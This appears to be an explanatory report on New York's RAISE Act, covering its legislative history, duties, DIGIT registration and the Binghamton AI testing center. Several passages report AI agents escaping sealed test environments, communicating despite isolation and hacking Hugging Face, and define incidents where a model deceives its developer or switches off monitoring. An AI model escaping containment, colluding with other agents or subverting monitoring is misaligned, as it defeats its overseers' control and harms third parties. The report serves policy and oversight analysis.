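# New York's AI testing center and enforcement of the RAISE Act

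## New York's frontier AI law, its regulators and the Binghamton center

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law that regulates the companies developing the most powerful AI models. From 1 January 2027, they must publish information about their models and report serious incidents to the state. The largest companies must also register and publish how they manage the most serious risks. Two other states, California and Illinois, have enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

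On 10 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched a research center at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), to test advanced AI systems. The same day, the state's Department of Financial Services opened registration under the RAISE Act. Despite the shared date, it is not obvious that the center is the law's testing arm.

### Models, tests and documents

The New York State Legislature defined a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model, the kind that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The number of operations is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can count them before anyone knows what the model can do.

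An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might ask a model questions that only a trained virologist could answer, see whether it can break into a sealed-off copy of a computer network, or try to talk it out of a refusal. Such tests carry their own risks. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that in several cases developers' AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The Act does not define an evaluation, but a developer that gives an outsider a model mainly for evaluation has not "deployed" it, and so does not have to make the disclosures that deployment requires.

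A safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

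AI oversight involves five jobs that are easily confused, and a body that does one has no automatic right to do another. Suppose a company's framework promises that staff will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. An evaluator runs a test like that on the model. A reviewer reads the framework and judges whether the promised test would catch anything. An auditor goes into the company, usually with access to its records and staff, and checks whether the test took place. A supervisor keeps the company on a register, receives its filings and follows up on them. An enforcer can go to court to seek a penalty if the company skipped the test.

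### How the Act came about

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats from New York City, sponsored the bill. In his statement on the signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Gounardes made the case for the law by citing expert warnings of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and a growing view that there may be little time to deal with these risks.

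The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), introduced on 27 March 2025, would have required every large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor was to see unredacted material, list any breaches, assess the developer's internal controls and sign the report. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted version, and the attorney general could have requested the full one. The draft also protected employees who warned the attorney general about dangerous work.

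Neither the audit nor the whistleblower protections reached the floor. Open States, a website that tracks state bills, lists amended versions on 3 June and 9 June, and both houses passed the second on 12 June. The passed version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) kept some of the firmest language. It forbade a large developer to deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its term for mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. It also required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them.

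The passed bill does not require a yearly independent audit, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed one among the new law's duties, with a copy of the report going to the state's homeland security division. The March draft did not mention that division, so the item may come from the print of 3 June. The firm's later alert, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), sets out the duties in the final Act and no longer includes an audit.

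The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on 9 December 2025. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to City & State New York (2025), her counter-proposal was nearly word for word California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that had itself changed a good deal under pressure from developers. Legislators accepted the California text as the base and won a few changes that strengthened it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), two lawyers writing that month, judged that the bill's reach had been "dampened considerably" by the negotiations.

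Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed the changes that weakened it the following March, though commentators often describe the two as one act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted at the time that the enacted text did not yet include the agreed revisions. They came through a chapter amendment, New York's term for a second bill that changes a law the governor has just signed. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment replaced the whole June article and moved the effective date from ninety days after the original became law to the start of 2027. The later date appears in the codified text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible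 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

| Provision | First draft, March 2025 | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deploying a model that creates unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
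| Express right of the attorney general to see the full safety document | Yes | Yes, except where federal law requires redactions | No |
| Court orders, under the Act itself, as well as fines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dedicated oversight office and registration | No | No | Yes |

Two of these losses directly affect a testing center. Under the June bill, a test showing that a model was unreasonably dangerous would have been evidence that its release was illegal. Under the amended Act, a model's danger does not make its release illegal. A large developer violates the Act by failing to publish or report what it requires, misleading the public, or departing from its own framework. The replicable test records would also have given outside testers something to check, although the June bill only required developers to keep them and gave outsiders no right to see them.

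The rewrite also narrowed incident reporting. In the June bill, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) counted as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. In the amended Act, it counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The rewrite also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what the legislature had passed.

The final text is weaker in only some respects, however. It created an oversight office, funded by the large developers, with broad power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's 2026 alert contrasts this with California, whose law gives no such power to the agency in charge. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. Gounardes has since revived the first draft's idea of outside checks in a separate New York State Senate bill on third-party verification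 of developers' compliance.

The federal government may still challenge the Act. In December 2025, the month Hochul signed it, President Donald Trump issued an executive order announcing a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the New York and California laws could be prime targets. A White House official told Spangler in September that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation.

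### Two regulators and a research center

The statute does not name the oversight office that the amendment created. Hochul called it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), she announced it in her State of the State address. The office registers large developers, receives quarterly risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents, and supervises compliance. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which is better known for regulating finance but has also been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade.

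Enforcement belongs mainly to the attorney general, Letitia James, whom voters elect separately from the governor. Her new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit will also lend technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in the attorney general's office and help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children and the distribution of intimate images.

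The tasks of the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, are "independent" testing of frontier AI systems, scientific research and the training of AI safety experts, according to the summary of the governor's announcement in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). Researchers will examine, among other things, whether systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they can compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Empire AI, the state's public-private research computing project, provides the computing power, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). Binghamton University's page, *AI Responsibility and Research*, describes the center in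 more academic terms, as a center for "ethical AI research" and a research hub for the whole SUNY system.

All three took shape within a year:

- 21 January 2026: Hochul announced the center, with a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of the financial-data company Bloomberg. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) presented it as a place for research breakthroughs and trustworthy AI.
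- 21 September 2026: Hochul named DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Gilman became deputy director, in charge of rolling out the Act.
- 10 November 2026: Hochul launched the center. DIGIT opened its registration portal on the same day, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
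- 17 November 2026: James announced the ASSET Unit and chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it.
- 1 January 2027: the Act takes effect. Large developers must have registered by then.

Both regulators are still hiring. Hochul's office said in September that more full-time staff would join DIGIT over the following weeks and months, and the ASSET Unit was already hiring when James announced it. Both offices are new and deal with some of the most technically capable companies in the world, so they would clearly have a use for a university laboratory that tests those companies' models.

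The Act, however, gives its tasks to DIGIT and the attorney general and does not mention the center. Universities and Empire AI appear only in its list of exceptions, which exempts academic research on AI models and the Empire AI consortium from the Act's duties. Any link between the center and the regulators must therefore come from the general powers of the two offices, an agreement with the center, or a later law. Does the center's work reach DIGIT and the ASSET Unit, and if so, with what legal force?

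## Which developers the RAISE Act covers and what it requires

The Act's requirements, and which developers they apply to, determine how much DIGIT or the attorney general could use the center's tests. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), last revised on 3 April 2026, classify models by the amount of computing used to make them and companies by their revenue.

### Covered companies

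The RAISE Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips perform. A foundation model is one that was trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks. The law would therefore not cover a system that only predicts the shapes of proteins, however much computing its training used.

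A frontier developer is any person who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A company that starts a training run for which it intends to use 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, before the run reaches the threshold. The Act defines a "person" to include individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a government agency that trained its own model would apparently have no duties under the Act.

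A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are businesses that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. The revenue need not come from AI, so a small AI laboratory owned by a big supermarket chain would count as large. Investment is not revenue, so a start-up that had raised $5 billion but sold very little would not count. In the Act's first year, the test uses revenue from 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, so a company that has already classified its models for one state can use the same classification in the other.

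Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A chatbot that New Yorkers can use over the internet would presumably qualify, so the limit probably excludes very little. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests the limit may still help the law withstand legal challenges.

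### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which is narrower than it sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

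- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not cover harms that build up over many separate conversations or most breaches of privacy, although privacy is among the center's announced subjects. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss. The definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

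The Act also excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. To show that a model's advice on nerve agents poses a catastrophic risk, a tester would therefore have to compare it with what a reader could find in a library or through a search engine. A developer could not defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

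The RAISE Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. In the first, someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury. In the second, a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. In the third, a developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or bodily injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

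The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, so it is the most likely to come up in a laboratory, but it excludes behavior during an evaluation designed to elicit it. If testers are checking whether a model will switch off its monitoring, and it does, the developer has no incident to report. The deception must also be aimed at the developer, so deceiving only an outside tester would not qualify.

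In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Under New York's definition, a hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage could be reportable only as the fourth kind of incident. To qualify, the models would have to have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and breaking out would not be enough. California's law, which New York used as the base for its own text, did not cover the hack either, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed California's law, but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack.

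### The duties one by one

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | DIGIT, in confidence |
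| Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | DIGIT, in confidence |
| No false or misleading statements | All frontier developers, with an extra ban for large ones | At all times | Applies to statements to anyone |

Large developers must also register with DIGIT and pay a share of its costs.

**Safety framework.** The New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026) requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics. The first three are the thresholds at which a model's capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies in response, and its review before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the company's internal governance, its security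 for unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, its use of recognized standards, and how it updates the framework. The last two topics are the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight.

The Act lists the topics a developer's framework must cover and lets the developer set its own standards for each. For example, a developer must explain how it decides that a model can provide too much information about biological weapons, but it chooses the cutoff and can change it later. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

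A developer can redact the public version of the document as needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of the redactions and the reason for them, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted material for five years. The repealed version of the section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, was stricter. It required a developer to keep the full text for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

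No provision requires a developer to send its framework to the state. DIGIT can read the published version, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows DIGIT to consider a rule requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

A smaller frontier developer's **transparency report** must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

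Developers need the report only for models they deploy, so a model that stays inside the company does not require one. The Act does not define "substantially modified", and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to require new disclosures.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The developer therefore cannot extend the deadline by putting off its conclusion. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It can amend its report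 as it learns more.

Members of the public, presumably including researchers at Binghamton, can report incidents through the same channel. DIGIT must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It may pass developers' reports to other government bodies, and it must consider passing them to the attorney general. The reports are exempt from New York's public-records law. From 2028, DIGIT will publish anonymized and aggregated information about them each year.

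A developer can declare that it will follow a federal reporting standard instead of New York's if DIGIT decides that the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. The developer must then send DIGIT copies of its federal reports at the same time as it files them.

**Internal risk summaries.** Developers must give DIGIT a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A company may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it, to write code or help build the next model, and the summaries are meant to tell the state about the risks of that use. The Act does not say how many assessments a developer must make or how thorough they must be, but a developer that promises such assessments in its framework must carry them out. DIGIT has no express right to the test results behind a summary.

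DIGIT must limit access to staff with authority to see the summaries, and these too are exempt from the public-records law. (The exemption cites section 1421, although the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting slip.)

**False statements.** Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the Act requires, so a blog post or a remark to a journalist could break it. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

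### Outside testing, access and release

None of these duties requires outside testing. The list of framework topics and the transparency report requirements both mention third-party assessors, but they call only for disclosure, so a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. A regulator might argue that a company cannot describe how it handles "using third parties" if it uses none, but that is a weak basis for requiring outside testing.

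However, a developer can bind itself through its framework. If it promises there that an independent laboratory will test every new model's ability to help with biological weapons, skipping the test violates the Act. The developer could choose Binghamton, choose another laboratory, or make no such promise.

The Act also doesn't give any tester a right of access to a model. The exemptions for academic research and for models shared for evaluation make cooperation easier, but the company still decides which testers get access and what they can see.

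The Act dropped the June bill's ban on dangerous releases, so a bad test result does not stop a launch. If a large developer's tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, the Act still lets the company release it, provided that its framework allows the release and it publishes an honest summary of the results. Existing duties and remedies under other laws still apply. The Act's only condition on deployment is administrative. A large developer must have a current registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

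The Act lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement it and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, which might fill some of these gaps. A rule requiring developers to publish more about their outside tests would fit that wording well, but one requiring them to commission such tests, or open their models to Binghamton, would be much harder to justify. Gounardes's separate verification bill in the New York State Senate suggests that the current text does not go that far, because the bill would add the term "third party verifier" to the Act's definitions.

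### Models below the computing threshold

All of this depends on a model taking more than 10^26 operations to train, and some very capable models take fewer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Those releases came before the Act's effective date, so the practical question is how the Act would apply if Anthropic released similar models in 2027.

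The Act counts the computing operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the finished model a frontier model even though neither stage would have done so alone.

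The total also carries over from one version to the next. If a base model takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train and its first release adds 0.5 × 10^25, the total is 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If the company then uses another 1 × 10^25 on an update, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and the updated model is a frontier model. If the company instead trains a new model from scratch, the count restarts at zero.

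The Act is less clear about companies that build on another company's work. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it using little additional computing. The result is arguably a frontier model, because the original training run counts. The start-up is probably not a frontier developer, though, because that definition depends on the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use". The Act also does not mention distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. On a plain reading, if the smaller model is new, the computing used to train the larger one does not count.

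Counting the later stages seems to change little for Anthropic's models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reported a clarification that Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Some doubt remains about models that build on earlier ones. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic and OpenAI probably keep training the same base models and release versions along the way. The legal total for such a model would have to include all training from the original run onward.

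Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so training, or starting to train, even one model above the threshold would make it a large frontier developer, even if other Claude models are below it. Kaplan's "most" implies exceptions, and Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. Anthropic would owe every duty in the table for any model above the threshold.

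The developer would have almost no obligations for the smaller model. It could release the model without a transparency report, and its framework would not have to cover it. Even if the model helped someone kill sixty people, the event would not be a critical safety incident, because the Act defines both catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk therefore also covers only risks from frontier models.

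One possible exception would arise if Anthropic chose to include smaller models in its framework and then ignored its promises about them. The attorney general could argue that Anthropic had failed to comply with its own framework. Anthropic could answer that the Act applies only to frontier models, and the Act's wording better supports that reading.

A company that kept all its models below the threshold and had no plans to cross it would have no duties under the Act, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models were. A start-up with one model above the threshold and $50 million in revenue would have to produce the short transparency report, report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general can fine only large developers under the Act.

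More models may fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. In Nesov's rough example, if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10^26. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. That measure would reflect efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. New York's count includes that stage.

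Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a model exceeds the threshold. Before Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov had guessed that the company's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold. Afterwards he worked through a figure a quarter as large, which would put them under it. The difficulty is partly that chips perform far more operations per second at lower numerical precision, and outsiders rarely know which precision a company used. The Act does not expressly require a developer to disclose its total, in the transparency report or elsewhere, but DIGIT decides what the registration form must contain and could require the number there.

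## Registration and supervision by DIGIT

Only large frontier developers have to register through the portal that DIGIT opened in November.

Under section 1428 of the Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current "disclosure statement" on file with DIGIT and has paid its share of the office's costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). This ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is therefore the deadline for registering.

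The section gives no grace period to companies that come under it later. Because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 would need a filing in place on 1 January 2028. A retailer with billions in revenue that began training its first frontier model in New York in March 2027 would apparently need a filing in place on the day training started.

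### What a developer files

The disclosure statement must give:

- the developer's name and every other name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its major owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom handles inquiries about the Act from DIGIT and other government bodies.

A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more, and many listed companies have none. A private subsidiary of a listed company seems to fall under both rules, because the first applies if the developer is private and the second applies if its ultimate parent is public.

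DIGIT designs the form and can ask for more information. A developer that files on 1 December 2026 would have to renew by 1 December 2028. It would have to renew sooner if it sells the model or if the information changes materially, for example because a new investor buys a tenth of the company. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, so outsiders will be able to see who has not filed.

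None of the items that the statute itself requires concerns the safety of a model.

### Fees and fines

The Act sets no fixed fee and no cap. The Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the Act, including indirect costs, among the large developers in "pro rata shares". The section does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the work cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, each would pay $1 million under equal shares, while the biggest companies would pay most of the total if shares were based on revenue. The center is due to help DIGIT review safety frameworks, and if DIGIT paid for that help, it could plausibly pass the cost on to the developers.

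In section 1428, the department "assesses" developers only in the sense that it bills them. When Hochul signed the bill, the trade publication Government Technology reported that the new office would "assess large frontier developers", which sounds as if the office would examine their safety.

The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day. A company that registered a year late would owe $365,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of any large developer's revenue. The same daily fine applies to a developer that fails to correct false information in its filing. If a developer does not pay its share of the costs, DIGIT can levy an amount equal to what the developer owes. DIGIT must give notice and hold a hearing before it imposes any of these penalties.

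The "$1M fines" in the headline of Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) are the most a court can impose for a first violation when the attorney general sues. They are separate from the daily penalty for failing to file, but the two may overlap, because the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to "transmit a compliant document" required by the Act, and a disclosure statement is arguably such a document. A state spokesperson declined to give specifics about action against companies that do not register, according to Chip Dispatch.

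A company facing the daily fine could also point to a drafting error. The penalty clause applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the Act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer." The argument would probably fail because the intended meaning is clear enough.

### Disclosure or license?

The Act prohibits operating without a current filing, but it does not set up a typical licensing process, in which an agency judges applicants against a standard and can refuse a license or later withdraw it. The Act contains no approval step or standard for applicants, and it gives DIGIT no express power to refuse, suspend or revoke a registration. A developer meets the condition by filing the required information and paying its share. DIGIT could presumably check the paperwork and send back an incomplete form.

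Registration is therefore a disclosure requirement with a fee, which fits the general character of the law. As Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* interprets it, regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about making them show publicly that they have considered the risks.

Test results do not affect a developer's registration. If researchers at Binghamton found that a registered developer's model could shut down a power grid, the registration would still be valid.

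DIGIT could use its power over the form to give testing a small role in the process, by asking each developer to name the outside laboratories that had tested its models in the past two years. A developer that gave a false answer would risk the daily fine until it corrected the answer, but one that truthfully answered "none" would have complied. Requiring the test results themselves would be harder to justify, because the section otherwise deals with names, addresses and owners. A rule letting DIGIT refuse registration because of a bad result would be even harder to defend, because DIGIT's power is to implement the Act, which has no such condition.

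### Asking questions and making rules

The Act gives DIGIT little power to obtain information. Every large developer must name someone to receive DIGIT's inquiries, but the Act does not expressly require the developer to answer them, and it sets no deadline for answers. It also does not let DIGIT demand internal documents, interview employees, inspect offices or run a model. The superintendent of financial services, who heads the department, may have investigative powers under other laws, which the Act leaves intact. A developer that does answer may not mislead DIGIT about catastrophic risk, because the ban on false statements applies regardless of the audience.

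DIGIT could fill some of the gaps with rules, but the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) sets no deadline for adopting them. It gives three examples of further disclosures that DIGIT may consider requiring: information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and the safety frameworks themselves. The second example could mean either that developers would share their plans with the state or that they would plan how to share information after an incident.

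DIGIT could require developers to follow up their short first incident reports with the causes, the model's logs and the fixes. Such a rule could matter a good deal to a testing center, because outside researchers who saw this material could try to reproduce the failure. The rulemaking section does not mention outside experts or the center, so the rule itself or a separate agreement would have to provide any role for them.

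The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill that Senator Gounardes introduced on 15 May, would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks by 1 July 2028. Under the current Act, developers decide what counts as an adequate safeguard or test. The bill would mean that DIGIT needed its own view on this technical question, and a university laboratory could help it form one.

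The department also works on AI outside the RAISE Act. Faridi (2026) reports in *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight* that the department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, released a request for information on 3 December 2026 about AI agents that carry out consumers' instructions with little or no human involvement. The department is asking how banks, financial technology companies and AI developers deploy and supervise customer-facing systems. The request concerns consumer finance and is not a draft rule on catastrophic risk.

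DIGIT would also need to issue a rule before it could accept federal incident reporting in place of New York's. It would have to revoke that rule if the federal standard stopped being equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and then broke it would also violate New York's Act. California and Illinois have similar provisions. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* suggests that such provisions could spare developers duplicate work if Congress passes a national AI law.

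None of these powers lets DIGIT order a developer to pause training or withdraw a model. At the September press conference, Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems, as Spangler reported.

### The annual report

From 2028, DIGIT must send a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders. The report must contain the incident data, recommended changes to the Act and, in the words of the bill published by the New York State Legislature, "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety".

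That phrase is the Act's clearest basis for using the center's findings. DIGIT could summarize a year of tests at Binghamton and recommend amendments based on them. It would not need the developers' consent, but it would have to leave out anything that compromised trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report would not bind developers, but it would give the results to the people who can change the law. The Act requires DIGIT only to send the report to officials, but WRFA described it as a public report.

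### Who can see what developers file

| Material | Can the public see it? | Can DIGIT pass it on? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration filing | DIGIT publishes the list of filers. The Act has no special exemption for the rest. | The Act has no specific rule |
| Incident reports, from developers or the public | No, apart from aggregated information | Yes, to other government bodies |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, to other government bodies, with access limited to authorized personnel |
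| Safety framework | Yes, apart from redactions | The published version is open to anyone, and DIGIT has no automatic right to the full one |

DIGIT can share incident reports and risk summaries with "other governmental entities." These documents remain exempt from New York's public-records law after they are shared. In deciding what to send, DIGIT can consider how severe the incident was, whether the risk continues and whether it needs to coordinate with others. It may also weigh the danger to trade secrets or security.

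It is unclear whether DIGIT could send these reports to Binghamton, because the Act does not define "governmental entity". There is a reasonable argument that the center qualifies, since it belongs to a state university and "entity" is a broader word than "agency". However, the clause seems to have been written for regulators and emergency services, and the center is a research laboratory. DIGIT might instead treat individual researchers working for it as "personnel authorized to know", the Act's phrase for those who may see reports on internal use. The phrase is not expressly limited to DIGIT's own employees.

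Even if one of these readings is correct, the center is not entitled to the reports, and DIGIT would have to choose to share them. The Act also sets no terms for what a recipient may do with a report, which would be awkward for a university whose researchers expect to publish. If a confidential report led them to discover a weakness in a model, whether they could write about it would depend on an agreement with DIGIT or on some other law.

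The exemption from the public-records law covers incident reports and risk assessments but not safety frameworks. If DIGIT required developers to hand over unredacted frameworks, it would have to rely on the law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep them private. Developers would probably raise this in response to any such rule.

### Sharing reports with other states

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, proposed that states exchange confidential reports over an existing secure platform for financial regulation. New York is an obvious place to start because it put its AI office inside a financial regulator.

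Narayan worries that some of the worst risks may appear before a model reaches the public, because laboratories often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to test the agents' hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face.

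The Act's wording supports the claim that New York needs no new law. The sharing clause is not limited to government bodies in New York, so DIGIT could apparently send a report to California. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of California's emergency services office (Cal OES) links to a portal that takes matching material in confidence, including incident reports and periodic summaries of risk assessments. New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter, so sharing could give California up to twelve days' extra warning.

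The legal limits are mostly about confidentiality and reciprocity. New York's exemption applies only to its own public-records law. Once a copy reached an agency in another state, that state's law would determine who could request it, and DIGIT would want to check that law before sending anything. New York also cannot require other states to send reports in return.

A shared channel would also carry only what developers had to file. The exclusion for evaluations arguably did not cover the Hugging Face hack, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking and not their willingness to deceive, but the hack still might not have qualified as an incident in New York. It would more likely appear in a quarterly summary, if OpenAI had assessed the risk.

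### Staff and money

Marc Gilman is DIGIT's first full-time hire. According to WRFA, department employees with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and Hochul had also brought in the state's information technology office and its homeland security division. WRFA's account of the announcement includes no headcount or budget.

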